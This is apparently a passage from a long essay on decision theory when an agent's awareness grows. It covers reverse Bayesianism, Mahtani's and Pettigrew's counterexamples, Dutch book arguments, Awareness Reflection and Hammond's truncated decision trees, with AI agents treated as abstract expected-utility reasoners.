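The patient who valued the unknown differently on Monday and Tuesday lost money by changing that value for no reason. Thinking of a new possibility, however, seems to be a reason to change one's mind, at least about how likely things are. An AI in a large world will keep thinking of new possibilities, so the threat of losses can keep its beliefs coherent only if it works for these discoveries as well as for ordinary evidence.

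### How bets fix the response to evidence

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, uses the example of a friend called Jan, who might be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. An agent gives these possibilities credences (degrees of belief) of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12, and then learns that Jan is not a conservative. The standard rule for responding to evidence is conditionalisation. If E is the evidence, the new credence in any statement X is

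P_new(X) = P_old(X and E) / P_old(E).

The agent drops "conservative" and scales up the rest in proportion, so "liberal" goes to 3/5 and "centrist" to 2/5.

A bookmaker can profit from an agent that plans to do anything else. Suppose the agent plans to give "liberal" a credence of only 1/2 if it learns that Jan isn't a conservative. The bookmaker sells it a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if Jan is a liberal and is refunded if Jan is a conservative. The agent considers this price fair, since 3/12 × $1 + 7/12 × $0.60 = $0.60. At the same time, the bookmaker offers a side bet in which the agent wins 7 cents if Jan is not a conservative and loses 5 cents otherwise, which the agent also considers fair, since 5/12 × 7 = 7/12 × 5. If Jan turns out not to be a conservative, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents, which the agent now considers a fair price, so the agent loses 10 cents on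 the ticket. In total, the agent loses 3 cents if Jan is not a conservative and 5 cents if Jan is.

To arrange this, the bookmaker must know the agent's plan but doesn't need to know more about Jan than the agent does. The agent could have found the same bets by examining its own plan, so the loss counts against the plan.

Now suppose that the agent learns nothing new about Jan but acquires the concept of a leftist. It had no credence in "Jan is a leftist", so it has no number to put into the formula. Treating the missing credence as zero doesn't help. P_old(X and E) can't be larger than P_old(X), so if X starts at zero it stays at zero, whatever the evidence. Conditionalisation only moves probability between possibilities that already have some, and the agent has already given all of it to the other three. (AIXI's starting list is long enough to avoid the problem.)

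### Reverse Bayesianism

In 2013 Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When awareness grows, the agent should leave the ratios between its old probabilities unchanged. For any two of the old possibilities A and B,

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

If the agent gives the new possibility a credence of n, it therefore multiplies each old credence by 1 − n. Here is Jan's case with n = 1/5.

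| | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative | Leftist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 | not considered |
| After | 3/15 | 2/15 | 7/15 | 1/5 |

The name fits because the change is the reverse of conditionalisation. If the agent later learned that Jan is not a leftist, conditionalisation would restore its earlier probabilities of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12.

In some cases the rule is hard to dispute. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe an urn that holds 50 black and 50 white marbles. Someone unexpectedly adds red marbles, perhaps without revealing how many. However many there are, drawing a black marble must remain as likely as drawing a white one, because all the original marbles are still in the urn.

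The rule doesn't determine n. If the agent gave "leftist" a credence of 1/2, the other three would become 3/24, 2/24 and 7/24, and their ratios would be unchanged. The value of n can affect what the agent should do. Suppose someone offers it a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if Jan is a conservative. Before the discovery, the ticket was worth about 58 cents. Afterwards it is worth 7/12 × (1 − n) dollars, which is more than 50 cents only if n is below 1/7. So two agents with the same initial credences could make the same discovery, follow the rule and disagree about whether to buy. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, count this freedom among the key features of Karni and Vierø's model and add an assumption that narrows it.

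A discovery may also show that something on the old list was impossible. The original rule did not allow for this, but Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the model so that a discovery can reduce the probability of an old possibility to zero.

### When the old ratios should change

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives the strongest counterexample. A guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with the landlord, and hears someone singing in the shower. The guest thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so the guest has a credence of 0.5 in both "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant.

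If all the old ratios must stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely. That leaves no probability for a tenant other than Bob, so the guest can't take that possibility seriously even after thinking of it.

Restricting the rule to statements that exclude each other doesn't help. "Landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every case, so they would have to stay at 0.5 each. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so "Bob" would have to stay equal to "landlord", at 0.5, which again leaves the other tenant with probability 0.

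The natural answer is to keep the ratio between the credences in the landlord and Bob and let "a tenant" become more likely, but Mahtani's next example shows that this doesn't work as a general rule. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so they have a credence of 0.5 in both "tails" and "lion". Then they become aware that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives sensible responses in the two cases, assuming the new possibility gets 0.2 in each.

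| Shower | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | – | 0.2 | Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails, with either picture | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both cases have the same old credences and the same logical relations between the statements. But the landlord and Bob should remain equally probable, while heads should remain equal in probability to tails and not to the lion. A rule that uses only the old credences and the logical relations can't give both answers. Steele and Stefánsson had proposed keeping a ratio only if the new possibility is irrelevant to it, under a precise definition of irrelevance. Mahtani shows that their version allows the right answer about the shower but requires heads and the lion to remain equally probable, so the agent comes to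 think a fair coin is more likely to land tails than heads.

Pettigrew offers a different kind of counterexample. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1/3 in each of Jan's three possible affiliations, because it knows nothing about how common they are. It then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. It still doesn't know how common any of the views are, so it gives each of the four a credence of 1/4, as it would have done if it had known about all four from the start. "Liberal" now has a credence of 1/2 and "conservative" 1/4, so the ratio between them has changed from 1:1 to 2:1.

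This example is less convincing than Mahtani's. If the agent had taken its three equal credences from a survey, learning that liberals come in two kinds would give it no reason to change them. The argument works only if the equal credences came from ignorance, and dividing credence equally among the listed options has a well-known weakness, since naming ten kinds of liberal would raise the credence in "liberal" to 10/12. Pettigrew anticipates the objection that kinds of liberal belong on a lower level than liberals and conservatives, and answers that, in politics at least, the accepted levels don't indicate how common a view is. That may be so, but it is still a problem if other people can change an agent's credences this easily by inventing subdivisions.

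### Repairing the rule or doing without it

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by splitting the change into two stages. The agent first works out how its old statements correspond to those it can consider now, then applies the ratio rule. In the shower case, the guest might decide that "a tenant is singing" had meant that Bob was singing. The guest would then keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, and there would be no old ratio to keep for "a tenant" in its new, wider sense. In the coin case, the person might decide that "lion" had meant "tails", and keep heads and tails equally likely.

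This rescues the rule, but the result now depends mostly on the first stage, because an agent can use the ratios only after it has decided what its old beliefs were about. Roussos suggests that agents should match old statements to new ones conservatively, changing as little of their earlier reasoning as possible, and calls this a partial proposal.

Mahtani thinks the guest had some attitude to the other tenant all along. If the singer turns out to be another tenant, a first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised, but a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. This difference is hard to explain if neither had any attitude to the possibility beforehand. Perhaps both already had a credence that they weren't using, and ordinary conditionalisation can explain how their beliefs change when evidence brings the possibility to mind.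 This is plausible for possibilities that an agent can already describe but has overlooked, such as another tenant or a fact in an AI system's memory. It is least plausible for radically new concepts, which Mahtani leaves aside.

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, also defends standard Bayesian theory, by including a catch-all among the possibilities from the beginning. For example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book. They consider "novel", "poems" and "something else", with credences of, say, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. When they learn about short stories, they split "something else" into "short stories" at 0.2 and "something else again" at 0.3. The credences in "novel" and "poems" don't change, so their ratio doesn't either. On this view, every expansion is a refinement of the catch-all.

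De Canson argues that people can often sensibly assign a probability to a possibility they can't describe, contrary to the usual objection. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it probably isn't anything as ordinary as a novel. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has evidence that the true theory is one nobody has yet formulated. In both cases the catch-all may be easier to assess than the named alternatives. These examples show that a catch-all can have a well-founded probability, but they don't provide a utility for it, which was the harder problem in the Haitian investment example. They also imply that an agent whose credences in Jan's three affiliations add up to 1 had already made a mistake before it heard of leftists.

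### How people respond to surprises

Becker and colleagues tested whether people follow reverse Bayesianism. In their main experiment, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, without being told these numbers. They then estimated the probability of each prize, with payments that rewarded honest answers. Next, the experimenters revealed a second urn, showed that it held a new prize, and emptied it into the first. The students then made new estimates.

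The new urn held 15 balls, worth either 15 or 375 tokens each. Some students had heard at the start that there were exactly two prizes and had no warning of any change. The others knew that new balls might be added. This made four groups.

On average, the students came very close to the rule. The true ratio between the two original prizes was 24/36, or about 0.67, and the average change in the estimated ratio was less than 0.04 in every group. The students did lower their estimates of each original prize's share. The true shares fell by 0.08 and 0.12 in the updated urn, and the estimates fell by 0.08 to 0.10 and by 0.11 to 0.14, respectively. The departure from the rule was statistically significant in only one group, the students who expected that balls might be added and then saw the high prize.

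Individual students varied a good deal around the averages. Only 68 of the 343 students whose ratios could be compared kept the ratio exactly the same. In the group that departed from the rule, 61 students moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other. The rule therefore describes the centre of people's revisions better than it describes each person's revision.

Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students gave estimates for the two known prizes that added up to exactly 1, which left no probability for any other prize, even though the estimates were allowed to add up to less. These students included 182 of the 193 who had heard that new balls might appear, although they may have thought the question was only about the urn's current contents.

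In 2023, Becker and colleagues presented figures from a second experiment, in which 174 students at Warwick drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. After every draw, the students estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of a catch-all, "any other" colour. The ratios again didn't change significantly once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests. But when a new colour appeared, the students gave it and the remaining catch-all more probability in total than they had given the old catch-all. Becker and colleagues attribute this to a known bias towards giving a possibility more weight when its parts are listed separately. De Canson's account requires the total to equal the old catch-all's probability, so these students didn't follow it.

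Both experiments used urns in which the old ratio clearly should stay the same, so they don't bear on cases like the shower and the coin. The journal version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds a setting in which the whole situation might have changed, and participants in it eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one. Schipper (2025) proposes a rule that would allow this. The agent has several sets of probabilities and a degree of confidence in each. When it becomes aware of something new, it updates every set by reverse Bayesianism, updates its confidence in each, and then uses the set it now trusts most. An agent with even slight doubts about its original probabilities may therefore switch to another set, and it will look to an observer as if it has broken the ratio rule.

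### A sure loss of twenty cents

Suppose the agent is certain that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. It pays $1 for a ticket that is worth $1 if Jan is one of the three. It then becomes aware that Jan might be a leftist and gives this a credence of 1/5. The ticket is now worth $0.80 to the agent, so it sells at that price and loses $0.20, whatever Jan's politics are.

The agent followed reverse Bayesianism throughout, and dividing the remaining 4/5 differently would not have reduced its loss. An agent that gives the new possibility a credence of n loses n dollars. It could avoid a loss only by giving the new possibility zero credence, so a ban on every sure loss of this kind would forbid agents to learn from their discoveries.

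An agent that refuses to sell the ticket still loses a dollar if Jan is a leftist, and it only breaks even otherwise. Pettigrew uses bets like this to explain why the agent should give up its old credences once it knows that its list of affiliations was incomplete. With a credence of 1/3 in each of the three affiliations on the old list, the agent would pay £1 for a bet on each that returns £3 if it wins. It gets its £3 back if Jan has one of those affiliations but loses it all if Jan is a leftist, so the bets can lose money and never make any.

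So if the agent made a mistake, it was buying the ticket. But the agent could not have planned for the discovery that made the ticket a bad buy. As Pettigrew points out, anyone who asks how they would respond to the idea that Jan is a leftist has already had the idea. If the bookmaker had never thought of leftists either, and did not suspect that the list was incomplete, the profit was luck. A bookmaker who planned to profit by waiting for the agent to think of leftists must have been aware of something the agent was not. Gustafsson's requirement that the agent know the whole set-up in advance rules out such a case.

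The loss is also a problem for step 1 of the coherence argument, which connects losses with failing to maximise expected utility. This agent lost even though it maximised expected utility at every moment. Its credences obeyed the laws of probability before and after the discovery, and each trade was acceptable in expected value when the agent made it.

Pettigrew makes a related point about accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow goes from 0.4 to 0.6 without any new evidence. Whether or not it rains, their total inaccuracy over the two times is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A credence of 0.5 at both times would have given a lower total, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Pettigrew denies that this makes the change irrational, because the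 earlier credence is already fixed when the person reconsiders. They can only choose their credence now, and keeping 0.4 is more accurate than moving to 0.6 if the day is dry and less accurate if it rains. This resembles Gustafsson's point about sunk costs.

### Six arguments and three norms

Pettigrew examined six arguments for conditionalisation, which might show how the agent should change its beliefs if this sure loss doesn't. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but they support three different norms when awareness grows.

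- Anything Goes: the old credences place no constraint on the new ones.
- The Weak Reflection Principle: the old credences must be a weighted average of the credences that the agent's plan might lead it to adopt.
- Conservatism: the agent must keep its old credence in everything it had already considered.

Two of the arguments lead to Anything Goes. Peter Brown's 1976 argument uses the agent's old credences to calculate the expected practical benefit of each plan for changing its beliefs. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's argument uses them to calculate each plan's expected accuracy. With ordinary evidence, each possibility on the agent's list determines what the agent would learn if that possibility were true, and therefore which credences a plan would give it. But "Jan is a liberal" doesn't determine whether the agent will think of leftists, so the agent can't calculate a plan's expected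 value, and the arguments don't rule out any plan.

Someone could do the calculation for the agent by extending its old credences to cover the ways its awareness might grow. The result would be Conservatism. Pettigrew objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, which is that the agent should keep judging by its old credences.

The Weak Reflection Principle comes from the Dutch book argument, which Pettigrew traces to David Lewis, and from a similar argument about accuracy by R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew. If the old credences are not an average of the possible new ones, the agent will accept bets before and after the change that together lose money in every case on its original list. This reasoning carries over to awareness growth, but the principle is a very weak requirement. Suppose an agent gives "left" and "right" 1/2 each. It plans to lower "left" to 5/12 if it comes to distinguish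 two kinds of left-winger, and to raise "left" to 7/12 if it comes to distinguish two kinds of right-winger. Neither change makes much sense, but the plan satisfies the principle because the average of the two new credences is 1/2.

Since the agent can't consciously plan for a specific discovery, Pettigrew suggests that a plan might be a disposition, or merely a device for judging what the agent did. A computer program could have such a disposition if it had a general procedure for adding any new hypothesis. If a plan is merely a device for judging, the principle doesn't constrain the agent wherever awareness could grow in more than one way, because for any change the agent makes, someone can construct an opposite change that it would have made in other circumstances, so that the two average out.

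In the last two arguments, which don't involve plans, the agent should adopt the new credences that have the highest expected value according to the old ones. Dmitri Gallow's version measures value by accuracy, and the other measures it by practical benefit. Under refinement, the old credences come out best by their own standard, because the agent has no new evidence against them. This leads to Conservatism, so the credence in "liberal" must stay at 1/3 however many kinds of liberal there are. Under expansion, the old credences don't cover all the possibilities, so the agent can't use them to calculate an expected value, and the arguments again lead to Anything Goes.

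Pettigrew concludes that even Conservatism binds an agent only while the agent still sees the world through its old credences. New evidence rarely makes an agent abandon that perspective, because the agent has usually already considered that it might receive that evidence. Becoming aware of a new possibility is much more likely to do so, by showing the agent that it would have started with different credences if it had known of that possibility. Usually this affects only related beliefs. For example, someone who first hears of leftists may rethink Jan's politics but has no reason to rethink how many white rhinos are left.

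Pettigrew offers this as a description of when people abandon old credences, and denies that there is a rule for when they should. That makes the position hard to refute but of little use for prediction. Two equally capable AI systems could make the same discovery and end up with different beliefs, without either breaking a rule justified by the threat of losses.

### Growth that the agent expects

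Agents often know that their awareness is likely to grow. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of solar radiation management, a proposed technique for limiting climate change. Its global effects go beyond current science, so anyone considering it can expect to learn of consequences they have not thought of. They accept that unexpected growth can change beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways, but argue that expecting growth has much more orderly effects on what an agent should believe now.

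They call their principle for such cases Awareness Reflection. It extends an older idea, that a person's credence today should equal the credence they expect to have later, averaged over the ways things might go. If the agent thinks there is a probability pᵢ that its credence in A will become cᵢ, then

P_now(A) = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ.

To use this, the agent needs only some idea of how much its discoveries will change its beliefs, even if it doesn't know what it will discover.

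Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a Dutch book argument. The conservationist from their moth example can illustrate the reasoning. The conservationist is 90 per cent confident that the moth will eat the cactus, and is about to meet ecologists who are sure to raise new considerations. The conservationist thinks the meeting is equally likely to raise that confidence to 95 per cent or lower it to 65 per cent. The average is 80 per cent, so the current 90 per cent is too high.

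A bookmaker sells the conservationist a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the moth eats the cactus. For another 15 cents, the bookmaker sells an insurance policy that pays 30 cents if the conservationist's confidence falls. After the meeting, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at the price the conservationist then considers fair. If confidence rises, the conservationist gets 95 cents for the ticket. If it falls, they get 65 cents for the ticket and 30 cents from the insurance. Either way, they have paid $1.05 and received 95 cents, so they lose 10 cents. If their initial credence had been 80 per cent, the ticket would have cost 80 cents and they would have broken even.

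Here the bookmaker knows no more than the conservationist about what the ecologists will say. The conservationist also had all the information needed to arrange the bets, so this loss is a much better sign of a fault than the 20 cents lost on Jan's politics.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier ticket if the agent suspects that its list is incomplete. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it will soon think of another affiliation and give it a credence of 1/5, and that otherwise it will become certain that the list is complete. Its expected later credence in the three listed affiliations is 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.9. It should therefore give 0.1 to a catch-all now and pay no more than 90 cents for the ticket. At that price, it will lose 10 cents if it makes the discovery and gain 10 cents if it doesn't. An agent that suspects it is unaware of some possibilities can thus use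 Awareness Reflection to set the probability of its catch-all.

The answer is only as accurate as the agent's forecast of its own discoveries. If its evidence implies only that the chance of a discovery is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the credence it should have in its list ranges from 0.96 down to 0.84. This is the imprecision that DiGiovanni described, but here it affects the agent's beliefs about itself.

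Expecting to change one's mind is also a poor reason to change it now if the later opinion will be worse. Suppose an AI system predicts that someone's plan to confuse it with a stream of invented possibilities will shift its credences. It should not adopt the shifted credences in advance. Yet if it keeps its current ones, a bookmaker who knows of the plan can use the same kind of bets to guarantee it a loss. Awareness Reflection is therefore convincing only where the agent expects its discoveries to improve its judgement, and a Dutch book alone doesn't show whether they will.

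Steele and Stefánsson also apply the principle to preferences, which should fit those the agent expects to have once it is more aware. The principle is simplest to apply when every possible discovery would lead to the same preference. If the conservationist is sure that after the meeting they will prefer uprooting the cactus by hand, whatever the ecologists say, they should prefer it already. Otherwise they might pay to arrange a release of the moth and then pay again to cancel it. If the meeting could lead to either preference, they have to weigh how much better each option might turn out to be, even though they can't yet describe some of the outcomes that matter.

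## Choosing in decision trees that grow unexpectedly

Money pump and Dutch book arguments defend expected utility theory by showing that agents who violate it can be led into losses. Since the 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond has defended it differently, by asking what consistent behaviour would look like in every possible decision tree. In 2026 he extended this defence to agents who know that their trees omit some possibilities, and it is the best argument that the theory still holds under unawareness.

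### Expected utility without a money pump

A decision tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or something uncertain happens, and each path through it ends in a consequence. Hammond proved in 1988 that behaviour in such trees must maximise expected utility if it meets certain conditions, which he reviews in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*. His proof relies mainly on three of these conditions.

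1. The agent has at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every finite tree that anyone could build from a given set of consequences.
2. Whether an option is acceptable depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead.
3. If two trees make the same consequences attainable, the agent's acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees branch.

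In trees that contain only choices, these conditions imply complete and transitive preferences. In trees that add chance events with known, positive probabilities, they also imply the independence axiom. Adding continuity gives expected utility. For events with unknown probabilities, Hammond makes two more assumptions, including that the agent values a given consequence equally in every state, which let him derive the agent's own probabilities too.

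These conditions rule out the person who can't rank the egg against the album, even though none of them refers to a loss. Suppose this person finds both options acceptable when choosing between the egg and the album, and also when choosing between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Between the egg and the egg minus a dollar, only the egg is acceptable. Consider three trees that offer the same three consequences.

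- Take the album, or go on to choose between the egg and the egg minus a dollar. Anyone who goes on takes the egg, so the egg minus a dollar is not an acceptable result. By condition 3, it must be unacceptable in the other two trees as well.
- Keep the egg, or go on to choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Going on could lead to the egg minus a dollar, so the person must keep the egg. By condition 3, the egg is then the only acceptable result in all three trees.
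- Take the egg minus a dollar, or go on to choose between the egg and the album. The first option is unacceptable, and going on could lead to the album, which is also unacceptable. No option is left, which violates condition 1.

Condition 2 causes the problem because it requires the person to treat each later choice as if they had started there. It is another form of Gustafsson's separability principle, which Thornley's and Petersen's rules violate because they make choices depend on what the agent has already given up. Hammond concedes that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality". He presents them as a challenge to critics of expected utility to explain how they would choose in trees and not only in single decisions. Thornley and Petersen have since done that.

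Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) restates the result in terms of regret. In an example he borrows from Savage, a car costs $2,134.56 without a radio and $2,228.41 with one, and the buyer is inclined to include the radio because the extra cost looks small next to the price of the car. But he would never pay $93.85 to add a radio to a car he already owned, so buying the radio would be a mistake he could have recognised beforehand.

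Hammond starts with comparisons that specify, for any two consequences and any event, which consequence, if either, would be regrettable to choose. He calls these comparisons "prerational" if some way of behaving in every finite tree always avoids predictably regrettable consequences. He proves that they are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and obey a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, an agent that would prefer one act to another whether it knew it would rain or knew it wouldn't should also prefer that act before it knows. With continuity and some weaker conditions, prerational comparisons fit expected utility, and every state has a probability above zero.

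Completeness follows directly from Hammond's assumptions and definitions. He requires every set of options to contain at least one that the agent would not regret, and he defines an agent as indifferent between two options if it would regret neither. Someone who would regret neither the egg nor the album therefore counts as indifferent between them, which makes their choices across the three trees inconsistent. A critic who thinks the egg and the album are unranked will reject this definition, so the theorem is unlikely to persuade them.

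The word "predictably" matters more when agents are unaware of some possibilities. Hammond assumes a fixed, finite set of states. He excludes regrets that arise because the agent's decision tree left something out, leaving them for a later paper.

### Odysseus and the Sirens

In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) calls a decision tree "enlivened" when it grows in ways the agent could not have modelled accurately in advance. His main example is the myth of the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. Odysseus has to sail home to Ithaca, and the shortest route passes the Sirens' island. The sorceress Circe advises him in stages, and each stage adds something to his tree.

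Suppose arriving late is worth 6, arriving early 10, arriving early after hearing the Sirens 12, and dying on the island −100.

| What the tree includes | Avoid the island | Sail near it | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long route and a short one | 6 | 10 | Sail near |
| The Sirens, whose song nobody has resisted | 6 | −100 | Avoid |
| Wax to block everyone's ears | 6 | 10 | Sail near |
| Ropes to tie Odysseus to the mast, so that only he listens | 6 | 12 | Sail near |

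In the second tree, a sailor near the island could in principle sail on and arrive early. No sailor has ever had the willpower to do so, so a sensible sailor predicts that he would stay and die.

Earlier sailors used the first tree and died on the island. They chose the option with the highest expected utility in that tree and broke none of the axioms. But the tree lacked a state (there are Sirens), a consequence (death on the island) and some options (wax and ropes). The sailors could not have added any of these through ordinary learning from evidence.

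Most economic models of unawareness would handle the story by putting placeholders in the tree from the start, like the "none of the above" outcome that Karni and Vierø's patient considered. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends that approach to many periods, and the trees quickly become very large. With two possible actions and one known consequence, there are 4 histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three, because each discovery adds branches to everything that follows. Without discoveries, a tree with 4 histories after one period would have 16 after two and 64 after three.

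Hammond objects that such models rely on a universal set of states, which only an omniscient analyst could know in full. In his view, agents can suspect they are unaware of something without being able to construct such a set. His own trees do not rely on one, and branches added at one stage can grow further branches at the next.

His approach still relies partly on the list. He accepts that nobody can say anything about growth that the agent has not modelled at all, and that growth the agent has modelled fully is just part of a larger ordinary tree. He therefore works on the cases in between, where the agent allows for growth but can describe it only in part. His formal results also cover only finite trees that stop growing after finitely many steps, so there is a final set of states and a final set of consequences. The agent never has to write those sets down in advance, but he still assumes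 that they exist.

### Cutting the tree short

A decision tree can grow in two basic ways in Hammond's theory. An apparent end point can turn out to lead to further choices or events. Or an unforeseen event can interrupt a branch, after which the agent either continues as planned or ends up in a new part of the tree.

The second kind of growth would have helped the earlier sailors if they had suspected that something was missing. Suppose they gave a 5 per cent chance to an unforeseen event near the island, with value w. Sailing near it would then be worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × w, and the long route is worth 6. They should sail near if w is −50, which gives 7, but take the long route if w is −100, which gives 4.5. The two routes are equally good if w is −70.

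The sailors can't calculate w, because they can't describe what follows. Agents are often in this position even when they know roughly what is missing. Hammond gives the example of an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well. It can estimate the cost of drilling and the effect on local prices. Then somebody realises that a deeper well might lower the water table under neighbouring villages, so the agency has to consider whether to pay for a geological survey, and so on. At some point it has to stop adding branches and decide.

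Hammond calls this truncation. The agent cuts off everything beyond some point and puts a single number there, a "subjective evaluation". The number is the agent's estimate of the expected utility it would have found if it had been able to analyse the missing part in full. The agent then works backwards through what remains of the tree:

- the value of an end point is the utility of its consequence;
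- the value of a cut is its subjective evaluation;
- the value of a chance event or an uncertain event is the probability-weighted average of the values that follow it;
- the value of a choice point is the highest of the values that follow it.

Hammond's main result is that his earlier theorems still apply when the evaluations replace the missing consequences. Even if the sets of states and consequences expand between decisions, the agent can still maximise expected utility in each tree it uses. After every choice, it discards the branches it can no longer reach, adds whatever it has discovered or now has time to consider, and recalculates.

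An error by a chess champion illustrates why the agent should rebuild its tree each time. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, made a queen move against the program Deep Fritz that allowed checkmate on the next move. Thousands of much weaker players would have seen the threat. Kramnik said afterwards that he had worked out the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. Hammond attributes the error to Kramnik fixating on his old plan and failing to revise his model to fit the current position.

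The result depends on the following assumptions.

1. Every tree is finite, and so is the process by which it grows.
2. The three conditions of the 1988 theorem, or prerationality in their place, hold for every finite tree over the enlarged sets of states and consequences.
3. Every branch that follows a chance event or an uncertain event has a probability above zero.
4. Preferences are continuous, the agent values consequences in the same way in every state, and it does not rank all consequences equally.
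5. Every cut has exactly one number, on the same scale as the utilities.

The fifth assumption excludes the agents DiGiovanni described, whose evidence supports only a range, such as −50 to 50. Hammond's theorem describes agents that have already chosen a single number and gives no reason to choose one.

### The comparison with chess programs

Hammond supports his approach by pointing out that chess programs already use subjective evaluations with great success. Every chess position has a definite value: 1 if White can force a win, −1 if Black can, and 0 if best play leads to a draw. Databases contain these values for positions with up to seven pieces. In most other positions, a program can't calculate to the end of the game, so it looks some way ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches.

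One way to do this is Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many simulated games from a position, choosing moves partly at random, and averages the results. If White wins 60 games out of 100, draws 25 and loses 15, the position scores 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. AlphaZero combines tree search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Stockfish also assigns scores to the positions where its search stops, but it does so without playing games out in this way.

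These programs show that an agent can choose extremely well using estimates in place of final consequences. But they have two advantages that an agent in a large world lacks. First, a chess program knows every legal move, so it can simulate any game that could happen. A sailor who had never heard of the Sirens could imagine a thousand voyages past their island and expect to arrive early every time, because none of those voyages would include the Sirens. Second, chess programs can finish millions of games, so designers can compare the programs' estimates with the results and correct them. An agent making a decision about the next fifty years would have to wait fifty years for a single result to compare with its estimate.

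Hammond also mentions scenario planning, in which a firm works through a few possible futures in detail, chosen because they could affect its decision rather than because they are the most likely. This can draw attention to possibilities the firm would otherwise neglect but, like simulation, it covers only futures that at least one participant can describe.

### What ties one evaluation to the next

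An agent might have to choose between two routes. The closed route is worth 10, and nothing further happens after it. The open route is worth 8 plus a continuation that the agent can't describe but values at e. The agent takes the open route if 8 + e is more than 10, that is, if e is more than 2.

An agent that sets e at 1 takes the closed route, because 10 is more than 9, while one that sets e at 3 takes the open route, because 11 is more than 10. Both maximise expected utility, and they agree about everything they can describe. Someone who knows only that an AI system maximises expected utility therefore can't predict which route it will take. An observer who sees it take the open route learns that its e is at least 2, but not whether it is 2.1 or 200.

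Hammond acknowledges this. He writes that maximising expected utility doesn't require evaluations to be justified, though a richer idea of rationality would, and that the same is true of utilities and probabilities. So evaluations are no worse in this respect than the theory's other ingredients, since the theory has never specified what an agent should value.

When the tree grows, Hammond's theory ties the agent's new utilities and probabilities to its old ones, but not its evaluations. The new utility function extends the old one, so familiar consequences keep their utilities. Probabilities obey reverse Bayesianism, so the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. (Hammond says that the counterexamples to this rule lie outside the kinds of growth he considers.) But when the agent looks past a cut, it replaces the old evaluation with one calculated from the new branches and the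 evaluations at new cuts. It could value the continuation at 3 today and at −40 tomorrow without breaking any of Hammond's conditions.

Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection would add a constraint. If the agent expects a closer look to move e to 5 or 1 with equal probability, e should be 3 now. The constraint helps only as far as the agent can forecast its own changes of mind. Expected changes can also make it worth keeping a choice open. If the agent could look down the open route and still return to the closed one, it would go on if e turned out to be 5, for a total of 13, and otherwise go back for 10. Looking first would be worth 11.5 on average, compared with 11 for committing to the open route now.

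Hammond connects this with an argument that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made in 1974, that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be adjusted for the options it removes. He suggests that the precautionary principle, under which governments should hold back from possibly harmful actions until the science is clearer, is one rough way of making such an adjustment. He also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who objects that the principle gives no guidance once people take a wider view. An evaluation has the same weakness. A regulator can assign a low number to the unknown effects of a new pesticide and ban it, or assign a low number to the unknown effects of a ban and allow it. (Whether valuing open options amounts to seeking power is a question for "Whether avoiding losses makes an AI pursue goals".)

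Vierø's model ties evaluations together properly, but it needs two new axioms to do so. Under the first, the agent treats all the consequences it can't yet describe as equally good. Under the second, its attitude towards the unknown never changes, so it becomes neither more fearful nor more hopeful as it makes discoveries. An agent that satisfies these and seven other axioms maximises expected utility over many periods and assigns the unknown the same value in all of them.

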